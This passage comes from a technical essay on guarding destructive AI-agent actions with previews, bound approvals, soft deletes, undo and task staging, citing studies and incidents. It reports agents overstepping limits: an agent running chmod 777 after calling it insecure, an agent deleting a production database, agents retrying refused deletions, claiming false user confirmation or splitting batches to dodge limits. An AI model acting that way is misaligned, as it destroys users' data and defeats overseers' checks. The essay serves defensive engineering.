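| A pool runs out of spare capacity before the agent adds workers | Missed | Missed |
| An approval expires before the agent grants a role | Missed | Caught |
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot first | Missed | Caught |
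| Another program starts replacing the same credential | Missed | Caught |

The predicate check failed in all 20 trials of each hazard. The version and global checks caught the three hazards that changed the record but missed the other two, which were in separate tables that those checks didn't cover. The expired approval was easier to catch than it might be in practice, because the test recorded the expiry as a change to the record. If an approval expires only because time has passed, no version number changes.

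Zheng and colleagues then tried to fix the file deletion by adding a condition that no entry in the references table mentions the file. This prevented the deletion in all 100 trials where another program had already saved its reference. But when the other program was still saving its reference as the deletion began, the deletion succeeded in all 100 trials. The deletion waited for the other program to finish, but it still checked the condition against the references table as it was when the deletion statement started.

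One fix that works is to make both programs lock the file's row before doing anything else. The deletion gets the lock only after the other program has finished, and then looks for references in a new statement, which reads the current data. With this fix, there were no unsafe deletions, and the median time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. However, every program that adds a reference has to take the lock, including any written later.

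PostgreSQL does this locking automatically when a foreign key links the tables, which is why the `RESTRICT` rule reliably prevents the deletion of an account with a new order. ShiftGuard only marks a file as deleted and leaves the row in place, so `RESTRICT` would never apply. Soft deletes in a real company have the same weakness.

Some conditions aren't in the database at all. If the company changes its limit from 365 days to 730 while Maria is reading, no account changes and `days_unused >= 365` still holds. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, designed a system called ATR for cases like this. It records the facts behind a pending action and the conditions that justify it. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a faulty product, under a limit of £100, and waits for approval:

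| Change during the wait | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Updates the name and keeps the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keeps the refund |
| A correction shows that the product wasn't faulty | Sends the agent back to plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Blocks the refund |

When something changes, ATR rechecks only the conditions that the change could affect, an approach the researchers call selective revalidation. In one set of tests, it rechecked an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 for a system that rechecked them all. Even in the largest test, this saved less than 3 milliseconds, so speed isn't a good reason to use selective revalidation for deletions that wait for a person.

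In a more relevant test, the researchers changed the policy, lowering the refund limit just after ATR had checked it. All 100 refunds went through when the final write verified only the order's version, and none did when it also verified the policy's version. The 100 runs repeat a single scenario, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate a failure rate. For the customer accounts, the server could store the retention policy's version in the batch and compare it with the current version in the transaction that deletes the accounts. If the policy is in another company's system, one transaction can't cover both the policy and the accounts. By default, ATR refuses an irreversible action in that situation.

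ATR doesn't solve the problem of forgotten conditions, either. Developers wrote all of its conditions by hand, no language model took part in the tests, and the 210,000 main runs cover only 15 different cases. When the researchers randomly removed the recorded link to a critical fact in 5% of unsafe cases, about 5% of the unsafe cases got through. ATR lets developers link an action to every fact the agent read, which is safer when they aren't sure which facts matter, but makes needless checks and blocks more likely.

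### What the agent does after a refusal

A refused commit isn't necessarily the end, because the agent can try again. Zheng and colleagues showed four small models 1,839 refusals in which any retry would have been unsafe. What the models did next depended heavily on the error message:

| What the agent learned | Tried the same action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
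| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Llama-3.2-3B retried after 96.5% of the least informative messages but only 4.6% of the most informative. Stronger models would probably retry less often in every case, but a specific message costs almost nothing to add. The earlier pseudocode returns "refused: data changed", which is close to the worst option. A better reply for the three skipped accounts would be:

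```text
211 accounts deleted, 3 skipped.

Skipped because the account no longer meets "unused for 365 days":
Account 1041   Harbour Bakery    last used today, 14:02
...
```

This also discourages the agent from reporting that it deleted all 214.

An agent that retries can get past a version check without breaking any rule. After Firestore returns `FAILED_PRECONDITION`, the agent can fetch the current etag and call `delete_database` again. The new etag is valid, so the deletion goes ahead even though nobody has looked at what changed. For the customer accounts, the server can prevent this by accepting a new version number only if it comes from a new preview, which Maria also has to see.

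## Who approves the batch

The checks at commit confirm that the batch is the one the server previewed and that it is still valid. They don't show that anyone with authority over the accounts agreed to delete them. A confirmation token shows at most that a preview ran. The server returns the token to the model along with the preview, before any person has read the preview, so the model already has everything it needs to make the second call.

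Tableau's documentation calls human approval "a prompt-level expectation". Its tool for deleting workbooks instructs the agent to get the user's explicit approval, but the server can't check whether it did. MainWP warns that a faulty client could treat "hmm, maybe" as a yes, or falsely claim that the user confirmed. With a valid token, its server would delete the site in either case. For companies that don't trust the client, MainWP recommends blocking all destructive operations or hiding the dangerous tools from the agent. Either measure works, but neither suits a company that wants its agent to delete some sites.

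According to MainWP's *Security Model*, the server logs each tool's name, duration and outcome, but leaves out the arguments and the preview because they may contain private data. If an administrator later denies having approved the deletion of site 3, the log can't show whether they did. A stricter server would save an approval record with the batch ID, the approver's identity, the time and a hash of the text the approver read. The commit would fail without this record, and the model couldn't create it.

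### Five possible approvers

| Approver | What it can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The conversation and the preview | Repeats its own mistake, or notices the harm and continues |
| A second model | The call and whatever else the developer supplies | Misses some harmful calls, perhaps the same ones as the agent |
| A fixed rule | Counts and labels, such as the number of rows | Ignores everything the rule doesn't mention |
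| The user, through the agent's client | Whatever the client displays | Approves out of habit, or the client misreports the answer |
| A person, through a channel the agent can't write to | The server's own preview | Replies late, knows less about the task, or approves out of habit |

The agent can approve the batch without taking anyone's time, but it is probably the worst approver. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens. When the task led through the page containing the fact that made an action harmful, the DeepSeek agent always loaded that page before deciding, but it still confirmed the action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the researchers had put the fact. When they put it in an email that the task didn't require, agents almost never opened the email, and harmful actions rose to between 93% and 99%. A preview shows the agent the evidence before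 it decides, which seems to help but isn't enough. One DeepSeek version with reasoning switched on acted harmfully in 14% of the runs in which it opened the email and in 88% of the others, although it may have been more careful in general in the runs in which it looked.

Recognising a danger doesn't always stop an agent. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that judges `chmod 777`, a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file, to be insecure. The agent recommends a stricter setting, then runs `chmod 777` anyway.

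A second model may be more willing to refuse because it has no task to finish. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those it judges destructive or irreversible. Anthropic began making this mode the default on several plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These figures don't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

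Before a command that could discard uncommitted code changes, the classifier also receives a current list of those changes, which is in effect a small preview. A model that decides whether to approve `commit_delete` needs similar information, because the call contains only a batch ID. The server should send the batch description directly to the model, so that the model doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

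A fixed rule isn't affected by fatigue, as a human reviewer is. A limit of 500 accounts per batch blocks a batch that would delete 9,786 customers, but not one that would delete 214 wrong ones. If the server replies "refused: more than 500 accounts", an agent that is only trying to finish its task may split the job into 20 smaller batches. The server should therefore also limit the total for a day or a week.

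Rules based on tool names are weaker. *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation*, a guide from the Symfony web framework, includes a sample policy that allows any tool whose name contains "read", "get", "list" or one of three similar words, and requires user confirmation for all others. It would allow `delete_thread` and `delete_widget` without confirmation, because "thread" contains "read" and "widget" contains "get".

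### How a server asks the user

Elicitation is the Model Context Protocol's way for a server to put a question to the user through the client. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the current text of the specification, Maria's approval could work like this:

1. The agent calls `commit_delete` with the batch ID.
2. The server deletes nothing yet. It returns a request for input that contains its own description of the batch.
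3. Maria's client displays the description, shows which server is asking, and lets her accept, decline or cancel.
4. The client sends the original call again with her answer attached.
5. If the answer is `accept`, the server repeats its checks and deletes the accounts.

The main improvement over MainWP's procedure is that, in a properly built client, the model neither writes the question nor reports the answer. The three possible answers also leave less room for interpretation than a chat message. `decline` means Maria refused, and `cancel` means she dismissed the question without choosing, for example by pressing Escape. A server should delete nothing in either case, though it can reasonably ask again after a `cancel`.

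The StockTrim MCP Server, which gives agents access to inventory software, uses elicitation for four kinds of permanent deletion. In one example from its documentation, an agent tries to delete all the sales orders for a product. The user sees that the deletion covers 15 orders from 8 customers, worth $13,455 in total, and can't be undone. The revenue figure is useful because it would surprise anyone who thought the orders were test data. However, the user's approval may not be bound to those 15 orders. The documented tool deletes every order for the product, so unless the server saves the list, it would also delete any order that arrived while the user was reading.

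Elicitation still relies on the client. The protocol doesn't prescribe what the question looks like, and the server can't distinguish a person's `accept` from one sent by a script that accepts everything. Some clients don't support elicitation. Clients must declare support with each request, and servers must not send questions to those that don't. In that case, the server should refuse the deletion, because falling back on a flag such as `user_confirmed` would give these clients the weakest protection.

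The protocol also has a URL mode, which avoids most of this dependence. The server sends a link to a page on its own website. The client must show Maria the full address and get her consent before opening it, and neither the client nor the model may inspect the page or what she enters there. She reads the preview there and clicks a button, and the server records her decision directly. The client still returns `accept`, but this means only that Maria agreed to open the page. Model Context Protocol presents URL mode mainly for passwords, payments and logins to other services, but approving a large deletion seems a reasonable use.

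The server also has to verify who opens the page, because an employee could otherwise start a deletion and trick a colleague with more authority into following the link. An agent that controls Maria's browser while she is logged in could still click the button itself. Approval on her phone, under a login the agent doesn't have, would be safer.

If Maria's manager has to approve, the server can put the batch in a queue outside the conversation. Symfony suggests saving pending confirmations in a database and receiving the answers through a separate web address. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer's prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for a person to review. Slack is a separate channel only if the agent can't post there under the manager's name. The manager may also answer after the preview has expired, and may not know why Maria wanted the accounts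 deleted.

### How carefully people review

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

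Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't risking their own work, and people may well be more careful with their own customers' data. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who reviewed actions by hand approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do (40%). This is better than Anthropic's result, and the short session may explain part of the difference.

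*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% reported often approving at least one type of action without close review. The rate was nearly as high, 61%, among those who review code carefully. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warning people about the danger probably won't fix the problem. Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) reported approving destructive commands without close review less often. This is only a correlation in self-reported habits, but it fits the idea that people review better when they have something concrete to check.

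Reviewers also often can't tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. A server could record how long Maria had the preview open. If it was open for three seconds, that would be better evidence of whether she checked the 214 accounts than her assurance that she did.

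Human supervision has some value. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied interfaces designed to mislead users, for instance by hiding terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the deception when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Stopping a deletion too early does little harm, because the accounts can still be deleted later.

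Researchers found similar problems long before AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts studies of permission requests on Android phones, which found that users paid limited attention to the requests and often didn't understand them. Other studies found that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation.

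None of the recent experiments tested a preview of records to be deleted, and most permission prompts are much less informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the typical prompt in current products shows a raw command on a single line, which may not reveal what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program. If the project includes malicious code, the command can copy the user's login key without any sign of this in the prompt. People might judge a deletion better from a list of customer names. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, although rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

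### Asking less often and more clearly

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to request approval only when the decision matters. The StockTrim server requests approval for permanent deletions but not for creating a product, which a user can reverse by deleting it. The customer-accounts tool could likewise delete up to 20 test accounts without approval but always require approval to delete a paying customer's account. The type of account matters as much as the number, because a single account may belong to the company's largest customer.

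Users may not be the right people to choose these thresholds. In the simulated-day experiment, one group wrote four rules in advance for what the agent could do. Among the first 94 participants, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than manual approval did. An administrator could test a proposed rule on last year's deletions before relying on it.

Remembering a user's earlier answers is riskier still. The Symfony guide includes an "always" option that stores the user's answer under the tool's name. If Maria chose "always" for `delete_accounts` when the batch contained three test accounts, that answer would also cover a later batch of 9,786 customers. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting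 users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused one deletion may try to reach the same result another way.

Grouping related previews reduces interruptions without removing the review. MainWP allows a user to approve several previews in one reply if the agent shows them together. Each operation still runs with its own token, and the reply covers only what the user has seen. However, one bad item can get through among many good ones. *The blast radius principle* (2026), an essay on AI-generated commands, gives the example of a proposed clean-up of a programming project whose last command deletes `tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the user's entire home folder. It argues that people read the first lines of such a list carefully and skim the rest. So if 3 of the 214 accounts have unpaid invoices, they belong at the top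 of the list, with the reason next to each name.

The essay also recommends typed confirmation instead of a yes-or-no answer. An elicitation form can require this:

```json
{
  "mode": "form",
  "message": "Delete these customer accounts from production? ...",
  "requestedSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "count": {
        "type": "integer",
        "title": "How many accounts will this delete?"
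      }
    },
    "required": ["count"]
  }
}
```

The server compares the answer with the number in the batch. The form shouldn't set a default value, because the specification recommends that clients fill in defaults automatically, and Maria would then only have to click. Maria also has to type the number in the form, because in an ordinary chat the agent could read it in the preview and supply it itself.

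Having to type "214" makes it harder for Maria to approve the batch automatically, but she can do it without reading any of the names, and copying the number may soon become as automatic as clicking was. The essay's recommendation of typed confirmation is based on experience, and it doesn't cite a test. It might be better to ask Maria, before she sees the preview, how many accounts she expects. The server could then compare her answer with the batch, as it can with an agent's prediction.

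A company could also test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them an obviously wrong preview with no real batch behind it. This would show how often they catch mistakes, but it might not keep them alert for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of seeing the agent fail wears off quickly.

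### When nobody is there to approve

A clean-up job that runs at 3 a.m. can't wait for a person to approve it, so an administrator can replace MainWP's confirmation with a list of allowed tools. The list filters only by tool name, so it can't limit which sites a tool acts on. MainWP therefore recommends leaving out `update_all_v1`, which updates every site, and having the job name its sites in each call. But if the list includes `delete_site_v1`, a job that calls it on the wrong site will delete that site. The job can't use a login with fewer rights either, because all of MainWP's tools require administrator rights.

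MainWP makes it harder to turn confirmation off by accident. According to its *Configuration Reference*, the server ignores the setting that turns confirmation off if it is in a file in the server's working directory, where a careless agent or a downloaded project might have put it. An administrator has to use an environment variable or the user's personal settings file instead. An agent that can edit the personal file could still turn confirmation off, so the server should run under an account that the agent can't use.

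Turning off confirmation also turns off the required preview, which is unnecessary. An unattended job can still preview its batch and commit only that batch, with a rule in place of Maria:

```text
Delete without asking if:
  the batch contains at most 300 accounts
  the job has deleted at most 500 accounts this week, including these
  no account has an unpaid invoice or a legal dispute
Otherwise:
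  keep the batch and notify Maria
```

With these rules, the reversed comparison would produce a message in the morning instead of 9,786 deletions. The preview will have expired by then, so the server should make a new one for Maria to read.

A second model can review the batches that pass the rules, but the job needs a safe way to stop. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is available to approve actions, the job should end. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

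Someone should also review a record of what the job deleted, soon enough that any deleted data can still be restored. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing their agents' actions, and MainWP's own log, without the arguments, wouldn't show which sites a job had deleted.

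## Delayed deletion, undo and staging of whole tasks

A preview, a binding and an approval all do their work before the deletion happens. They can't help if Maria approves all 214 accounts and a colleague tells her the next day that one of the customers is suing the company. A soft delete gives her time to fix this. The commit marks the accounts as deleted, the company's software stops showing them, and a nightly job removes them permanently after a waiting period:

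```sql
-- at the commit
UPDATE accounts AS a
SET deleted_at = now(), deleted_by = 'batch-71'
FROM batch_items AS b
WHERE b.batch_id = 'batch-71'
  AND a.id = b.account_id
  AND a.days_unused >= 365;

-- to undo the whole batch
UPDATE accounts
SET deleted_at = NULL, deleted_by = NULL
WHERE deleted_by = 'batch-71';

-- every night
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE deleted_at < now() - interval '30 days';
```

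Saving the batch ID with each account lets one statement restore the whole batch. Atlassian had nothing like this for its 883 sites.

Soft deletes also create work for developers. Every query in the company's software has to skip the marked accounts. A delete cascade doesn't run on an `UPDATE`, so the 1,900 orders stay visible unless the tool marks them too. If a customer signs up again with the same email address during the 30 days, restoring the old account may break a rule against duplicates.

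### Errors visible before and after

| Mistake | Preview | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| The reversed comparison selects 9,786 accounts | Obvious to anyone who reads it | Customers complain within minutes |
| The filter reads the wrong date column and selects 214 wrong customers | Visible if the reader recognises the names | Helps if one of them complains in time |
| A nightly billing job still needs the accounts | Probably invisible | The job fails that night |
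| The server emails 214 customers that their accounts are closed | Visible if the preview lists the emails | Too late |

The right waiting period depends on how quickly someone would notice the mistake. Losing a live database stops a service at once, so two days may be enough, though a deletion at six on a Friday evening would become permanent on Sunday evening. Customers who haven't logged in for a year are unlikely to notice within two days that their accounts are gone, so 90 days would be more sensible.

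A reliable way to recover deleted data can partly make up for weak safeguards against deletion, as Tableau Cloud's recycle bin does for the computable token on workbook deletions. This only works if the agent can't empty the bin or shorten the retention period. A tool such as `purge_deleted_accounts` would again let the agent delete data permanently in one call.

### Railway's 48 hours

Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, used to keep deleted volumes (the disks that hold a service's data) recoverable for 48 hours if a user deleted them in its dashboard. Deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API in late April 2026, after an agent used the API to delete the production database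 of the software company PocketOS.

The API had no delay because Railway had designed it for developers writing deployment scripts, who expected each command to run immediately. The delay therefore protected people using the dashboard but not agents, which mostly use the API or MCP. A waiting period belongs in the code that the dashboard, API and MCP all share.

The API call also deleted the records of the volume's backups, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway's first messages suggested that it couldn't recover either the database or any backup. Railway did recover the data, and it keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. It now delays the deletion of ordinary backups too. A backup that is deleted with its volume is useful after a disk failure but not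 after a mistaken deletion, so the login that can delete the original shouldn't be able to delete every backup.

### Storage, erasure and effects elsewhere

Soft-deleted data takes up as much space as before. If an agent deleted files to free space and finds the disk still full, it may look for something else to delete, or for a way to delete permanently. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command shell, a program for running text commands, that keeps the old version of every file a command changes. The user can undo a command much later, and only disk space limits how far back the history goes. The paper suggests discarding the oldest versions automatically when space runs short. An agent that writes a few very large files could then cause the shell to discard copies that someone needs to repair last week's mistake.

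Undoing an old change can also conflict with newer ones. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of installing a package and then a second one that depends on it. Removing only the first breaks the second, and comparing file versions wouldn't reveal the conflict.

Marking a row as deleted may not satisfy the law, because the row still contains the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay. For these requests, any waiting period before permanent deletion has to fit within the legal deadline. The company also needs a list of the people whose data it has erased, so that it can erase the data again if it restores an old backup.

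Restoring the accounts also doesn't recall anything that has left the company's systems, such as the closing emails.

### Compensation and sagas

When a company can't reverse an action, it can sometimes offset it with a second one, called a compensation. A refund compensates for a charge, and an apology partly compensates for a mistaken email. The saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, pairs each step of a task with a compensation. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

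Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to groups of agents. In their example, the agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If the Cologne hotel has no room, the saga runs like this:

```text
Done:     flight out → Berlin hotel → train to Cologne
Fails:    Cologne hotel
Undone:   cancel train → cancel Berlin hotel → cancel flight
```

The traveller ends up with no bookings but may not get all of the money back, because the airline may charge a cancellation fee. A saga also has no isolation, so other people can see and react to the half-finished task. For example, the hotel may have turned away another guest while the Berlin reservation existed.

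SagaLLM keeps booking references, cancellation rules and deadlines outside the model's conversation, since a model can lose track of them. The published tests support that choice. In one, Claude 3.7 rescheduled a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay with a plan that left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade. But these were planning exercises, so they provide little evidence about cancelling real bookings and even less about restoring deleted data.

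Deletions are hard to undo in a saga because the compensating step needs a copy of the deleted data. Even with a copy, a recreated account may get a new number, while the old orders still refer to the previous one. A task that refunds a customer's balance, cancels the subscription and deletes the account should therefore delete the account last, so that no later failure requires restoring it.

### Undo by a program or by the model

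*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs failures in cloud services and undoes repairs that make things worse. Before each attempt, the software records the state of the service and a severity score based on alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is no worse afterwards, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo program reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one illustration, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade is kept. Another leaves the score at 30, so the program restores the service's earlier state.

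STRATUS refuses any command that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead, so the agent gets a soft delete without having to ask for one.

On 13 simulated failures, with GPT-4o as the model, undoing made a large difference:

| After a failed repair | Failures fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
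| Stop | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Try again from the damaged state | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the gap between 3 and 9 is hard to dismiss. The design would help less with the customer accounts, because deleting 214 wrong customers needn't trigger an alert or make a machine unhealthy. The score wouldn't change, so the deletion would stay. Atlassian's monitoring missed its deletions for much the same reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo isn't practical for every change, particularly changes inside applications or in outside systems. Their design also allows only one agent to make changes at a time.

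The undo program in STRATUS follows a fixed procedure. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *UndoBench* that leaving the repair to the model is riskier. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which a change succeeded but the confirmation got lost. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the matching runs with the fault. Two commercial models showed a similar gap.

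Simply retrying an unconfirmed call produced a duplicate, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of runs. Keeping a local log of the agent's calls barely helped (51.7%), because the log couldn't show whether the first call had gone through. Idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, eliminated duplicates in the three tasks whose services supported them, but the other nine tasks lacked that support, so the overall rate fell only to 45.4%.

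Retrying a refund can refund the customer twice, whereas retrying an account deletion does no extra harm. Compensations therefore need the same protection against retries as the original commits, and the server has to provide it.

### Knowing the terms of undo in advance

An agent often can't tell whether a service allows undo, or for how long. Gyawali and colleagues propose that every service return an "undo context" with its reply, giving the time limit, any other conditions and the information needed to start the undo. Some services could reverse an action but not the payment for it, and others could reverse nothing. A service that calls another would combine both sets of terms and return the earlier deadline.

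Suppose the company keeps deleted accounts for 30 days but their attached files for only 7. The reply to Maria's commit on 1 October could be:

```json
{
  "result": "211 accounts deleted",
  "undo": {
    "tool": "restore_batch",
    "batch": "batch-71",
    "until": "2026-10-08T14:03:00Z",
    "not_restored": ["closing emails already sent"]
  }
}
```

This is still a proposal, and it needs developers at every service to write undo routines. For destructive operations, the terms would also arrive too late, because the reply comes after the deletion. The preview should include the terms, so that Maria knows before she approves that she has seven days to change her mind.

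A guard can block a call based on how reversible it is. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) graded each tool by how fully another tool can reverse it. The best grade is an exact reversal, followed by a reversal that works only under a stated condition, then compensation at a loss. The two lowest grades cover actions that permanently use something up and actions that affect outside systems. POLAR scores a sequence of calls by its least reversible step and blocks anything below a fixed limit.

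Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and subject area. On simulated airline bookings, they rose by 0.11 to 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for four of six models, but on retail tasks the score of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues point out that these scores don't measure prevented harm. Still, the retail result suggests that a guard that blocks every call it can't undo also blocks work that users want. Requesting approval for those calls seems better than blocking them all.

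### Harm that no single preview contains

Suppose Maria's agent makes three calls, each with an accurate preview:

1. It exports the 214 accounts to a temporary file. The preview lists one new file.
2. It deletes the accounts. The preview notes that someone could restore them from the export.
3. It clears the temporary folder. The preview lists 60 temporary files, none in use.

Maria could reasonably approve all three calls, and no copy of the accounts would be left. The second preview was correct when she read it, but the third call made it false.

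*Cordon*, the June 2026 paper on grouping an agent's actions into transactions, gives an example of how an agent could leak a secret key. While investigating an outage, the agent reads logs that contain the key, summarises them, writes a note and posts a message to the team's Slack channel. Every call is routine, but the message exposes the key if the summary includes it. Someone reviewing only the message may not know where the text came from.

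Previewing the whole task gives the reviewer a chance to see such connections. Railway's dashboard has a simple form of this. It collects a user's changes, such as a new service and a removed database, and displays them together. Nothing takes effect until the user deploys them, and the user can first discard individual changes. Cordon does this automatically for an agent's tool calls:

1. The software applies changes to files in a shadow copy. The agent sees its own edits and deletions when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
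2. It holds messages and requests to outside services in an outbox.
3. It records which earlier results went into each change or message.
4. It checks everything together against a set of rules. For example, text derived from a secret may not go to an unauthorised destination.
5. If the task passes, the software applies the changes and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

A database branch offers a similar trial area but has no outbox.

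Holding everything until the end doesn't suit every task. If the agent has to email a supplier and act on the answer, it must send the email before the task is complete. Cordon's shadow copy also covers only local files and settings. Cordon would presumably treat a call to `commit_delete` on a remote server as an outside effect and hold it in the outbox, but the server would still have to supply the preview.

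### Cordon's 45 risky workflows

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful result, such as writing to a sensitive file, leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harm occurred. Adapters that imitated existing kinds of defence, such as output filters and restricted environments, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards.

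The 45 workflows combine nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, and each workflow was apparently tested against only one adapter. The total of 14 therefore covers nine separate defences, each tested on five cases. A company that used several defences at once might well have stopped more, and the adapters may be weaker than the products they imitate.

In the mass-deletion case, a clean-up command stayed inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work, so a restricted environment could let it through. Cordon rejected the task because the total number of files marked for deletion exceeded a limit. An ordinary preview with the same limit would have been enough. The evidence for staging whole tasks comes from the leaks, where the harm depended on a connection between calls.

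| Mode | Average time per workflow | Text processed by the model, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 seconds | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, user approves everything | 31.4 seconds | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, user rejects risky actions | 23.6 seconds | 1.42 million |
| Cordon, mixed answers | 31.1 seconds | 1.45 million |

Cordon took 22.7% longer than no protection when approval was given, and was 7.5% faster when it was refused, because the task ended early. The saving of 24.6% to 27.9% reported in the paper's introduction leaves out the time spent waiting for approval. All of these workflows were risky, so much of the saving comes from stopping bad tasks, and the paper gives no timings for ordinary workflows. On two standard benchmarks without planned attacks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% in both cases on the other).

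In a separate test with five scripted mistakes, Cordon's rollback discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. Two basic commands in Git, a common tool for tracking versions of files, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the task could resume in none of their trials. With a clean-up command added, the task could resume in 12 of 15 trials. It couldn't resume when the mistake had changed a file's permissions, which Git didn't fully restore.

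Cordon's score of 45 out of 45 probably overstates how well it would do in a real company. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves, and they defined violations using the same rules that Cordon checks. The test therefore wouldn't include a harm outside those rules, such as deleting an export that someone was relying on. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Software that blocked every task would also stop all 45, and the two benchmarks only partly rule out needless blocks because their tasks don't closely resemble the risky ones.

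This gap extends beyond Cordon. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It identified only one study of agent applications in production.

### Matching the method to the operation

The table lists prevention and repair together because most operations need some of each. Where the third column has "no", only the preview and the approval protect against mistakes.

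| Operation | Before it happens | Can anyone undo it? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 214 customer accounts | Preview, saved batch, check at the commit | Yes, until the waiting period ends | Soft delete, restored as a batch |
| Delete a disk or a whole database | Preview, approval through a separate channel | Yes, until the waiting period ends | Waiting period on every route, backups under another login |
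| Drop a database column | Test on a branch | Only from a copy | Backup made just before the change |
| Change cloud settings | Saved plan | Usually | Return to the recorded settings |
| Edit or delete many local files | Staging of the whole task | Yes, while old versions exist | Restore the old versions |
| Book, order or charge | Approval that shows the price and cancellation terms | At a cost | Compensation, protected against retries |
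| Send emails or publish data | Hold until the task passes its checks | No | A correction or apology |
| Erase a person's data at their request | Preview, check of the person's identity | Only within the legal deadline | Short waiting period, then removal from backups too |

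## Does the pattern bound the damage an agent can do?

A company that has built all of this may want to claim that its agent can now damage only what someone has approved. That claim depends on four premises:

1. Most harmful deletions look wrong in a preview.
2. Someone or something checks the preview and rejects the harmful ones.
3. The commit can do no more than the preview showed.
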